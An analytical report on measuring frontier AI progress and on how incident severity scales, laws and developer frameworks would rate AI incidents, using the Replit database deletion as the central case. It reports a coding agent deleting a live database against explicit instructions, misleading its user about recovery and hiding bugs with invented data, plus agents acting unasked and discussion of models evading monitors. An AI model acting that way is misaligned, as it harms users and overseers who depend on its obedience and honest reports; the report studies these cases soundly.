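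Whether the objections matter depends on how the horizons are used. If the human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be double its correct value, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time, and METR relies most on estimates for long tasks. Forecasters of harm also need accurate horizons, not just an accurate trend, because they want to know whether a model can complete a particular attack today.

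In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with records of real work and argues that both the level and the growth it shows are misleading. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting a curve like METR's through the midpoints of those ranges suggests that the agents completed half of tasks that would take a person a little over two hours. The same calculation for March, when the rates were 23% and 13%, gives about 50 minutes, so this task length doubled roughly every five months, against every three on METR's tasks. The calculation is crude, and OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to give the agents, but a gap this large suggests that METR's figures overstate what the models can do in a working company.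 Burglars and malware authors also work in messy environments, so the same discount may apply to some forecasts of harm.

### Joining old and new tests on one scale

Evaluators can also avoid relying on any one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine models' published scores on many benchmarks into one ability figure for each model.

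We can put an old test and a new one on a joint scale if some models have taken both. Suppose that every task in a test is equally difficult, and that model A scores 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Under the formula, A's ability is 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the new one's, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. Model B scores 60% on the new test, which puts it 0.4 units above that test's difficulty and 4.0 above the old one's. B would therefore score about 98% on the old test, which it has not taken. The scores on the old test would rise from 90% to 98%, but B is 1.8 units better on the joint scale, so its odds of passing any given task are six times A's.

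Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5 at 150, GPT-5.5 Pro (released in April 2026) at 161.7, and Claude Fable 5 (released in June) at 162.5. The gap between the last two is well within the uncertainty. The uncertainty range grew from 3.6 points for GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 5.9 points for GPT-5.5 Pro six months later. Newer models tend to have fewer results on tests hard enough to separate them, which would widen the range.

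The index can only measure ability within the range covered by its benchmarks, so if all of them were saturated, the index would be too. New benchmarks can extend that range and keep scores comparable with earlier ones, but only if some models take both the old and the new benchmarks. The method also treats ability as a single quantity. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at judging evidence gets one number that describes neither skill well, and that number rises if the developer trains the model for the tests in the index.

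The choice of benchmarks matters when using the index to measure the pace of progress. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, with the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models on them by trial and error. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

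### Trials with people

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps someone do a job, which researchers call *uplift*. Researchers randomly assign the model to some people or tasks and not others, then compare the results. For dangerous abilities, they might compare novices who have only the internet with novices who also have the model. The result is a difference in success rates or a ratio of working times. This measure has no fixed maximum, and it reflects real harm more closely than a benchmark score does because it includes what people achieve with the model.

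Trials that compare people working with and without the model are slow, expensive and usually small. Suppose two of 20 beginners succeed at a task without the model, and eight of another 20 succeed with it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 55. The model could therefore make little difference, or it could enable most beginners to do the task.

METR has found that randomized trials also become harder to run as models improve. Its 2025 trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced developers were doing in their own open-source projects, and the developers took 19% longer with AI. A follow-up suggested that newer models speed up the work, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. Others ran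 several agents at once, so the time spent on each task was no longer a meaningful measure.

Suppose AI cuts half of a developer's tasks from ten hours to eight and the other half from ten hours to two, halving the total time. If the developer keeps the tasks with the larger savings out of the study, the trial will show a saving of only a fifth. The missing tasks matter more as models become more useful, so this method also loses range, even though it has no ceiling in theory. Volunteers with no stake in the work might not withhold tasks, so a trial of beginners in a laboratory may remain useful for longer than one of professional programmers.

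### Forecasting rare failures

If a model never fails a behavioural test, the result can only put an upper limit on its failure rate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to get more information from such a test by estimating the probability, however small, that the model would fail on each question, rather than running each question once and recording whether it failed. This is easiest when the failure is a specific piece of text, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. When the failure is defined more loosely, testers have to sample many answers.

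They then extrapolate from the worst questions, much as engineers use a few decades of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood. The researchers found that, in the tail of the distribution, if the worst failure probability is written as 1 in 10^k, k shrinks by about the same ratio with every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a failure probability of 1 in 10^6 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in questions, it will fall to 2.7 for 10,000 questions, 1.8 for 100,000 and 1.2 for a million. The worst question in a million would then cause the failure about one time in 15. Testers who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

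According to the researchers, forecasts of this kind worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, including requests for help with dangerous chemistry. The forecasts depend on real users asking the same mix of questions as the testers, and an attacker who searches for a weak point will find it much sooner than predicted. A model that recognises tests could also invalidate the forecast. Testers must decide in advance which failure to look for, so the method cannot forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

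### Expert judgement and staff surveys

When models reach the ceiling of the available tests, developers ask the people who use the models. Surveys cost little, and a question such as "how much faster do you work?" has no maximum answer. An early example was Anthropic's survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which cited a survey of how staff used the model, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers. METR's 2025 trial had also shown how inaccurate self-reported speedups can be. Developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

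The answers have since become more extreme. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people had put little effort into, and individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

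If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it moves only 1.85 times as fast overall. An employee who thinks mainly about the accelerated half could honestly answer "12".

OpenAI instead asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A trade-off may be easier to judge than a multiplier, but the answers are still opinions because nobody has to make the trade.

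Experts' forecasts have not done much better. In January 2026 Cotra, who had studied AI progress for years, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By February, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research at Anthropic substantially, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) All these forecasts were too low, which is a reason to treat expert reassurance about a saturated test with some suspicion.

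### Evidence from inside the company

Outsiders can also look at the company's own records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the development of its models. Their data included scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

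METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

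METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had estimated earlier, in the system card for Haiku 5.5, because METR had access to Anthropic's newest models and included them. But the calculation still relies on an index of easily checked tasks. "Twice as fast" on that index means that a model's log-odds of passing a given task grow twice as fast, and useful research may not speed up by the same factor.

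The result also depends on the analysis. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 with other defensible choices, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It said the 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic had been catching up, so that its earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' are. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from Mythos, a model that came from a much bigger training run. Allowing for the jump, he gets about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were the main reason METR could publish for its conclusion, but not its main reason overall.

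That reply may be right, but outsiders cannot check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and let METR say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. The argument is reasonable, but a company with commercial secrets would make it in any case. No law entitles METR to access, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community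 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports critics' further concern that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do such work at all.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of progress. In August the company reported a speed-up of less than 2. METR, which had access to Anthropic's private figures, calculated 1.97, according to Rodriguez. The uncertainty interval is more than a full point wide, so this estimate can't be distinguished from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. When a quantity is this hard to measure, a developer would do better to act when the interval first reaches the threshold than to wait until the central estimate does.

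### The size of the harm

None of these tests measures how much damage would follow if someone used the ability or the model used it unprompted. A risk forecast that multiplies a chain of factors represents ability as the probability of completing each step. If a model already completes a step 95% of the time, perfect performance would raise the forecast by only about 5%. An overflow test changes the forecast much more when it reveals an ability that earlier models lacked, such as completing an attack that previously always failed at the last step.

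Unlike a test score, the damage from each success has no fixed maximum, and it depends on things that no test of the model covers, such as whether a clinic has backups. Trials with people come closest to measuring harm because they show how many more users could carry out a dangerous task with the model's help, but they stop before anyone gets hurt. Forecasters have to base their damage estimates on the systems the model can reach and on records of past incidents.

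## How do existing scales turn an incident into a severity level?

Existing schemes rate incidents in four ways. Some rate each type of harm separately. Laws set a threshold above which a company must report an event, and AI developers set their own thresholds for the harms they most want to prevent. Other schemes grade how far people have lost control of an AI system. Applying all four to one real incident shows how much they differ.

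### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a Replit coding agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than a thousand business executives and a similar number of companies. According to Lemkin, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He restored it anyway. He also complained that the agent had earlier covered up bugs with invented data.

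This case is similar to the hypothetical clinic, where a backup also prevented a disaster and left only a nuisance. Nobody was hurt. The cost is uncertain, but it was mostly hours of work, so we can reasonably assume it was less than $10,000.

### Rating each type of harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, first used a single scale for all harm, which appears on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. "Negligible" means minor, easily fixed inconvenience or expense, and "Minor" means limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties. "Moderate" covers injuries without deaths, or material effects on people's finances, property or liberties. "Severe" covers a small number of deaths or grave injuries, or significant disruption across a region or country. "Critical" covers many deaths, or serious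 national or global disruption.

The Replit deletion is Negligible if judged only by the harm that occurred, because Lemkin remedied it easily. But from Minor upwards, each definition also includes harm that nearly occurred, so a rater who thinks Lemkin came close to losing his data for good could choose Minor or even Moderate. A reader who sees only the grade can't tell whether it reflects actual or potential harm. CSET's annotators used this scale on 100 incidents. They rated 46 Negligible, 19 Minor, 12 Moderate and 6 Severe, and could not settle on a level for 16, which leaves at most one Critical.

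CSET's later harm framework, by Hoffmann and Frase, addresses whether an AI harm occurred, a question that comes before severity, and has no severity levels. It requires someone or something that suffered harm or could have, an AI system, and a direct link between the two, meaning that the harm would not have occurred if the system had behaved differently or had not been involved. When a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, it was not an AI harm, because the cause was that staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 did cause an AI harm, because its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity later, and wrote that research on how to measure it was ongoing, particularly for intangible harm.

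*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) took ten harm categories from CSET and defined a five-level severity scale for them, with numbers where possible. A language model applies the scale to the reports in the AI Incident Database. In the 2025 version, the model first summarised each incident and listed the harms. It then rated the harms in a separate step using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify incidents. The model also wrote a short justification for each rating, so readers could find out why a rating was wrong.

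The project is now MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, and it has 13 categories. The three additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. MIT FutureTech, a research group, has published the levels for the original ten, which it also gave to experts in a survey on how much harm AI would do by 2030. Four of the ten are:

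| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to brief, local disruption | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread regional disruption to failure of critical services | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
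| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion | Data on more than 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion upwards | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The Replit deletion can be rated one category at a time. Nobody was injured, so physical harm is level 1. Infrastructure is also level 1, because one app lost its data for a short time. Financial loss is level 1 if the recovery cost less than $10,000, but 150 hours of work at $100 an hour would make it level 2. Privacy is level 1 because nobody outside the project saw the records, as far as Lemkin's account shows. The other categories, from environmental damage to democratic norms, don't apply, and the tracker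 gives level 1 to any type of harm that nobody reported. If the recovery cost less than $10,000, the deletion is therefore level 1, or Negligible, in every category.

When an event causes several types of harm, the tracker keeps a separate level for each type, whereas MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest level that applied. The highest-level rule is simple, but it assumes that a level 3 in one category is about as bad as a level 3 in another, which Mylius does not claim. The top of level 3 is 99 casualties or $100 million, about $1 million per casualty, while the top of level 4 is a million casualties or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per casualty. The thresholds therefore don't reflect a consistent value for a life.

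The financial levels also have a gap between $10 billion, where level 4 ends, and $100 billion, where level 5 starts, so a $50 billion loss has no level. A rater would have to round it up or down, and for losses that large, this would probably be the most important decision in the rating.

### Legal thresholds

The main AI laws set a threshold above which a company must report an incident, but they do not assign incidents a severity level.

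In the European Union, Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition contains no numbers. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) object in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that developers have no measurable threshold for "serious" harm to health. To detect a breach of fundamental rights, a developer would also have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what breaches each one, and work out what a breach looks like in its own data.

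The EU AI Act grades incidents indirectly, through its reporting deadlines. Article 73 gives providers of high-risk AI systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. A power cut therefore ranks above a death on this measure, presumably because the deadlines reflect how quickly the authorities need to act as well as how bad the harm is.

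It is not entirely clear which of these duties apply today. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, took effect on 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the EU AI Act's *Article 113*. But a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had come into force and postponed the section that classifies systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

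The amendment did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report is in force even though the rules that identify who has that duty are not. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* interprets this to mean that makers of certain regulated products have had to report since August. But a company could reasonably argue that it can't be the provider of a high-risk system before the law classifies any system as one.

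The Replit deletion would fall below the threshold in any case. The only outcome that might fit is serious harm to property, but Lemkin recovered the data. General coding is also not among the listed high-risk uses.

California's SB 53 uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define a *catastrophic risk*, not an incident, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

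What companies have to report is a *critical safety incident*, which can take four forms:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

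The figures therefore matter only for the second and fourth forms. One injured person is enough if a model's developer has lost control of it. Gomez and colleagues describe SB 53's thresholds as 50 casualties and $1 billion, and warn that they leave a gap for incidents of moderate severity. The warning is right about financial and psychological harm, which the law covers only in extreme cases, but too strong for physical injuries. Gomez and colleagues also quote a separate definition in the law's whistleblower protections, under which property damage from a theft of weights counts as well.

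The Replit deletion matches none of the four forms. Nobody stole any weights, no catastrophic risk materialised and nobody was hurt. The fourth form looks closest, but it covers deception of the company that developed the model, and the agent allegedly misled its user. Nothing in the event pointed to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage either. The law was also not yet in force. Even now, it requires reports only from companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes a company that builds an agent on someone else's model.

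New York's RAISE Act originally set a different threshold, which it called "critical harm", of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature amended the act in 2026, and it now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The remaining differences are in timing. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

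Legislators could set a threshold between California's high numerical ones and the EU's undefined "serious". Gomez and colleagues point to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which sets the EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies. Its thresholds include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000. A company can check each of these in its own records within hours. An agent that wiped a bank's customer database and left it unavailable for two days would cross several of them, even if nobody was hurt and the bank recovered every record.

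### Developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. It covers risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage in one incident. These thresholds closely follow those in California's SB 53, which also counts people with serious injuries toward the 50.

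OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the same phrase for something much worse. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar threshold is at least a hundred times the legal figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, which makes sense because one of them exists to satisfy regulators. But someone who reads that a model poses no significant risk of severe harm needs to know which document the claim comes from. On MIT's scale, a loss of $1 billion is level 4 and a loss of several hundred billion is level 5.

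OpenAI uses these lines to decide whether to release a model, so it grades models rather than events. Its Frontier Governance Framework sorts abilities into three tiers. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can reliably complete complex tasks with several steps, but it deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to. A Tier 2 model matches a human expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

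The Replit deletion falls far short of either definition of severe harm. A loss of $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of $1 billion. The deletion is also weak evidence of the underlying model's tier because, as with the clinic's agent, deleting records doesn't require great ability.

OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan sets out how staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Staff then investigate and check whether the law requires a report. The Frontier Governance Framework does not include the plan's severity levels, so outsiders can't apply them to Replit's case or check how OpenAI has applied them to its own incidents.

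### Loss-of-control scales

The schemes described so far mainly measure damage. People who worry about losing control of AI care less about the damage in Lemkin's case than about the agent acting against an explicit instruction.

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to place loss-of-control events on a graph with two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to stop the harm, which covers both preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions and halting the process it has already set off. The researchers searched 130 publications and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost.

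They turned each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, the scale's figure for human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. Two lines divide the graph into three regions. *Deviation* covers events that cost less than $1.4 billion (a score of 62). *Bounded loss of control* is very damaging and hard to contain, but people eventually contain it. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as in extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

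Stix and colleagues class the Replit deletion as a Deviation. If it cost $10,000, it would score 27, and it would have had to cost about $1.4 billion to reach the threshold. It also ranks low on persistence, since Lemkin could stop the agent and restore the data.

They argue that without the line, the word "control" covers too much. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Read literally, that includes the Replit deletion and a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The *International AI Safety Report* requires "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes both. Stix and colleagues prefer a narrower reading of the code, partly because the code treats loss of control as a systemic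 risk with a significant effect on the EU market, and partly because none of the 12 scenarios cost less than the threshold.

The second reason is weak. There are only 12 scenarios, and they may lack small outcomes because people who write about losing control of AI choose dramatic ones. The threshold could also have been set elsewhere. It comes from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. For earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, the figure was $100 million. Stix and colleagues took the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation.

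The graph also gives less information than two axes normally would. The scenarios rarely gave enough detail to estimate persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same cost for both axes, and every scenario with a single cost estimate has the same score on each. They consider this good enough for the 12 scenarios and accept that cost may not be the perfect measure. However, a separate persistence score would be most useful for a program that copies itself from server to server and resists removal while doing almost no damage. It should score low on severity and high on persistence, but if cost determines both scores, it is only a Deviation.

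The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. Analysts watch for seven indicators, which include scheming, deception, self-preserving behaviour and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. The warning level depends on where and how often they appear:

- **Level 0:** no indicators in research, testing or real use.
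- **Level 1:** indicators in research or controlled tests only.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have failed, corrective measures don't work, and harm occurs at scale.

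The Replit deletion was an isolated incident in real use. If Lemkin's account is right, it involved deception and arguably self-preserving behaviour, which the institute says includes concealing errors. That makes it Level 2. But the institute's summary doesn't specify whether an event must meet all the conditions of Level 4 or just one. If one is enough, the deletion is Level 4, because the hours Lemkin lost are measurable harm. The sensible reading is that an event must meet all the conditions, because otherwise almost any accident that showed an indicator would rank one level below total loss of control.

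Strictly, these levels describe the state of the evidence across the whole field, not single events. One more deletion like Lemkin's would not change the level, but ten with the same pattern could raise it to Level 3, even if every user recovered the data.

### What happens when the facts change

The schemes mostly agree that the Replit deletion was minor. They would disagree more if the same failure had worse consequences, for example if Lemkin had not recovered the data and had lost $200,000, if the agent had done this to 1,000 companies in one night at a total cost of $200 million, or if it had wiped a hospital's medication records and a patient had died.

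| Case | MIT harm level | Must a developer report it under SB 53? | Apollo's category | Institute's warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 Negligible | No | Deviation (27) | 2 |
| No recovery, $200,000 lost | 2 Minor | No | Deviation (36) | 2 |
| 1,000 companies, $200 million lost | 4 Severe | No | Deviation (56) | 3 or 4 |
| Hospital records, one death | 3 Substantial | Only if it counts as loss of control | Deviation | 2 |

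The third case is Severe on one scale and only a Deviation on another, and a developer would not have to report it to California, because nobody was injured and the loss is below $1 billion. The results differ because the systems have different purposes. MIT's levels are for sorting every kind of incident, so they have to distinguish a $200 million loss from a $200,000 one. SB 53 is meant to alert the state to possible catastrophes, and Apollo's line marks events that a national government would plan for. With the lower of the two Homeland Security figures, about $140 million after inflation, the third case would no longer be a Deviation.

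In the fourth case, it is unclear whether SB 53 requires a report, because the law covers deaths caused by "loss of control of a frontier model" but does not define loss of control. An agent that ignores an instruction not to touch the records could qualify under the EU code's definition, but not under Apollo's, because the harm from one death falls below its $1.4 billion threshold. A developer could reach either answer in good faith, and would have 15 days to decide. In the EU, a death that an AI system caused even indirectly is a serious incident, but whether anyone has to report it depends on whether the system is high-risk.

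The severity of the third case also depends on how people count incidents. If the agent's behaviour that night is one incident, its financial loss is level 4, but if a database lists a separate incident for each of the 1,000 companies, each one is level 2 (Minor). MIT's tracker rates incidents as the database lists them, so an editor who decides whether to merge reports can change the severity by two levels for the same harm.

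## Which harms do severity scales miss, and what happens at their top level?

Gomez and colleagues wrote a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, then stress-tested it on ten incidents. In two of them, the outcome also depended on whether reports were merged. The procedure worked well for events with a clear start, severe harm and an identifiable AI cause. It had more trouble with harm that is slight for each person but affects many people. Severity scales have a different problem at their top level, which has to cover every disaster above a certain size.

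### The procedure and its ten cases

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and older reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. They reduced these to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Causation: whether AI was a causal factor, and how confident the assessor is about that.
2. Scope: whether existing rules exclude the event, as some do for military uses.
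3. Immediate escalation: whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or a developer lost control of a model. Any of these is enough, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Pattern: whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones in a set period. If so, the assessor rates the whole group together.
5. Severity: whether there is harm in one of MIT's categories, and whether it reaches level 4 (Severe) or 5 (Catastrophic).
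6. Spread: whether containing the incident takes coordination between countries.
7. Irreversibility: whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Near miss: whether a narrowly avoided incident revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share.

The three possible verdicts are "escalate", meaning that countries need to coordinate a response; "alert", meaning that they should share information or offer help; and "discard", meaning that no international response is necessary. The stated rule is to escalate an incident if it meets the criterion for immediate escalation, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. For each incident, the team asked which criterion would have applied and what evidence would have been available at the time.

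| Incident | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| 2. Thousands of users made sexualised images of people without their consent, using the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| 3. Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
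| 4. Chatbot users in mental distress, across several companies | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| 5. A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Below the threshold, but with wider relevance |
| 6. Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| 7. The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
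| 8. OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| 9. Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| 10. The GRU-linked Pravda network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

The ricin case shows a weakness in the order of the criteria. Immediate escalation is meant to catch help with weapons before anyone is hurt, but an assessor reaches that step only after accepting that AI was a cause, which may not be known early in a plot. In the school shooting, OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations, so AI was a means of detection and the alleged failure was a human decision. Discarding the case is consistent with the criteria, but it means the procedure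 doesn't cover a developer that fails to pass on a warning.

Security researchers got into Moltbook's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software log in to accounts. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised harm at level 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. The near-miss criterion identified a case that a scale of realised harm alone would have ranked low.

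### Level 3 in several categories, level 4 in none

Grok's users worked independently, and at the peak they made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, including some of minors. At that rate, a million images would take just over six days. The mental health case has no single event behind it. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and there were reports of hospitalisations and deaths.

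When the team applied the scale's written descriptions, neither case reached level 4 in any category, though both reached level 3 in several. None of the descriptions fitted the main harms, which were distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity. Yet regulators had clearly treated both cases as severe.

The team escalated both cases because of the pattern criterion. A single image might score 2 or 3, and a single troubling conversation falls below any threshold, but after grouping the events the team rated the image case 4 to 5 and judged that both cases met the severity criterion. The paper does not explain how a group can reach level 4 when no category did. Most likely, the 3s come from applying the written descriptions strictly, while the 4 to 5 rating is the team's overall judgement of the pattern. If so, the assessors escalated these cases by overriding the scale, and another team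 using the same scale could have stopped at level 3.

Gomez and colleagues point out that the scale has no way to combine categories. A rule for combining them would probably help less than one might expect. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below, three equal harms at level 3 add up to only about half a level more than one of them, since log₁₀ 3 = 0.48. It would take ten such harms to raise the total by a whole level, or 100 on MIT's financial scale, where level 3 runs from $1 million to $100 million. Categories also overlap. The same humiliating image can count as both a privacy violation and an attack on someone's rights, so adding the categories would count part of the harm twice.

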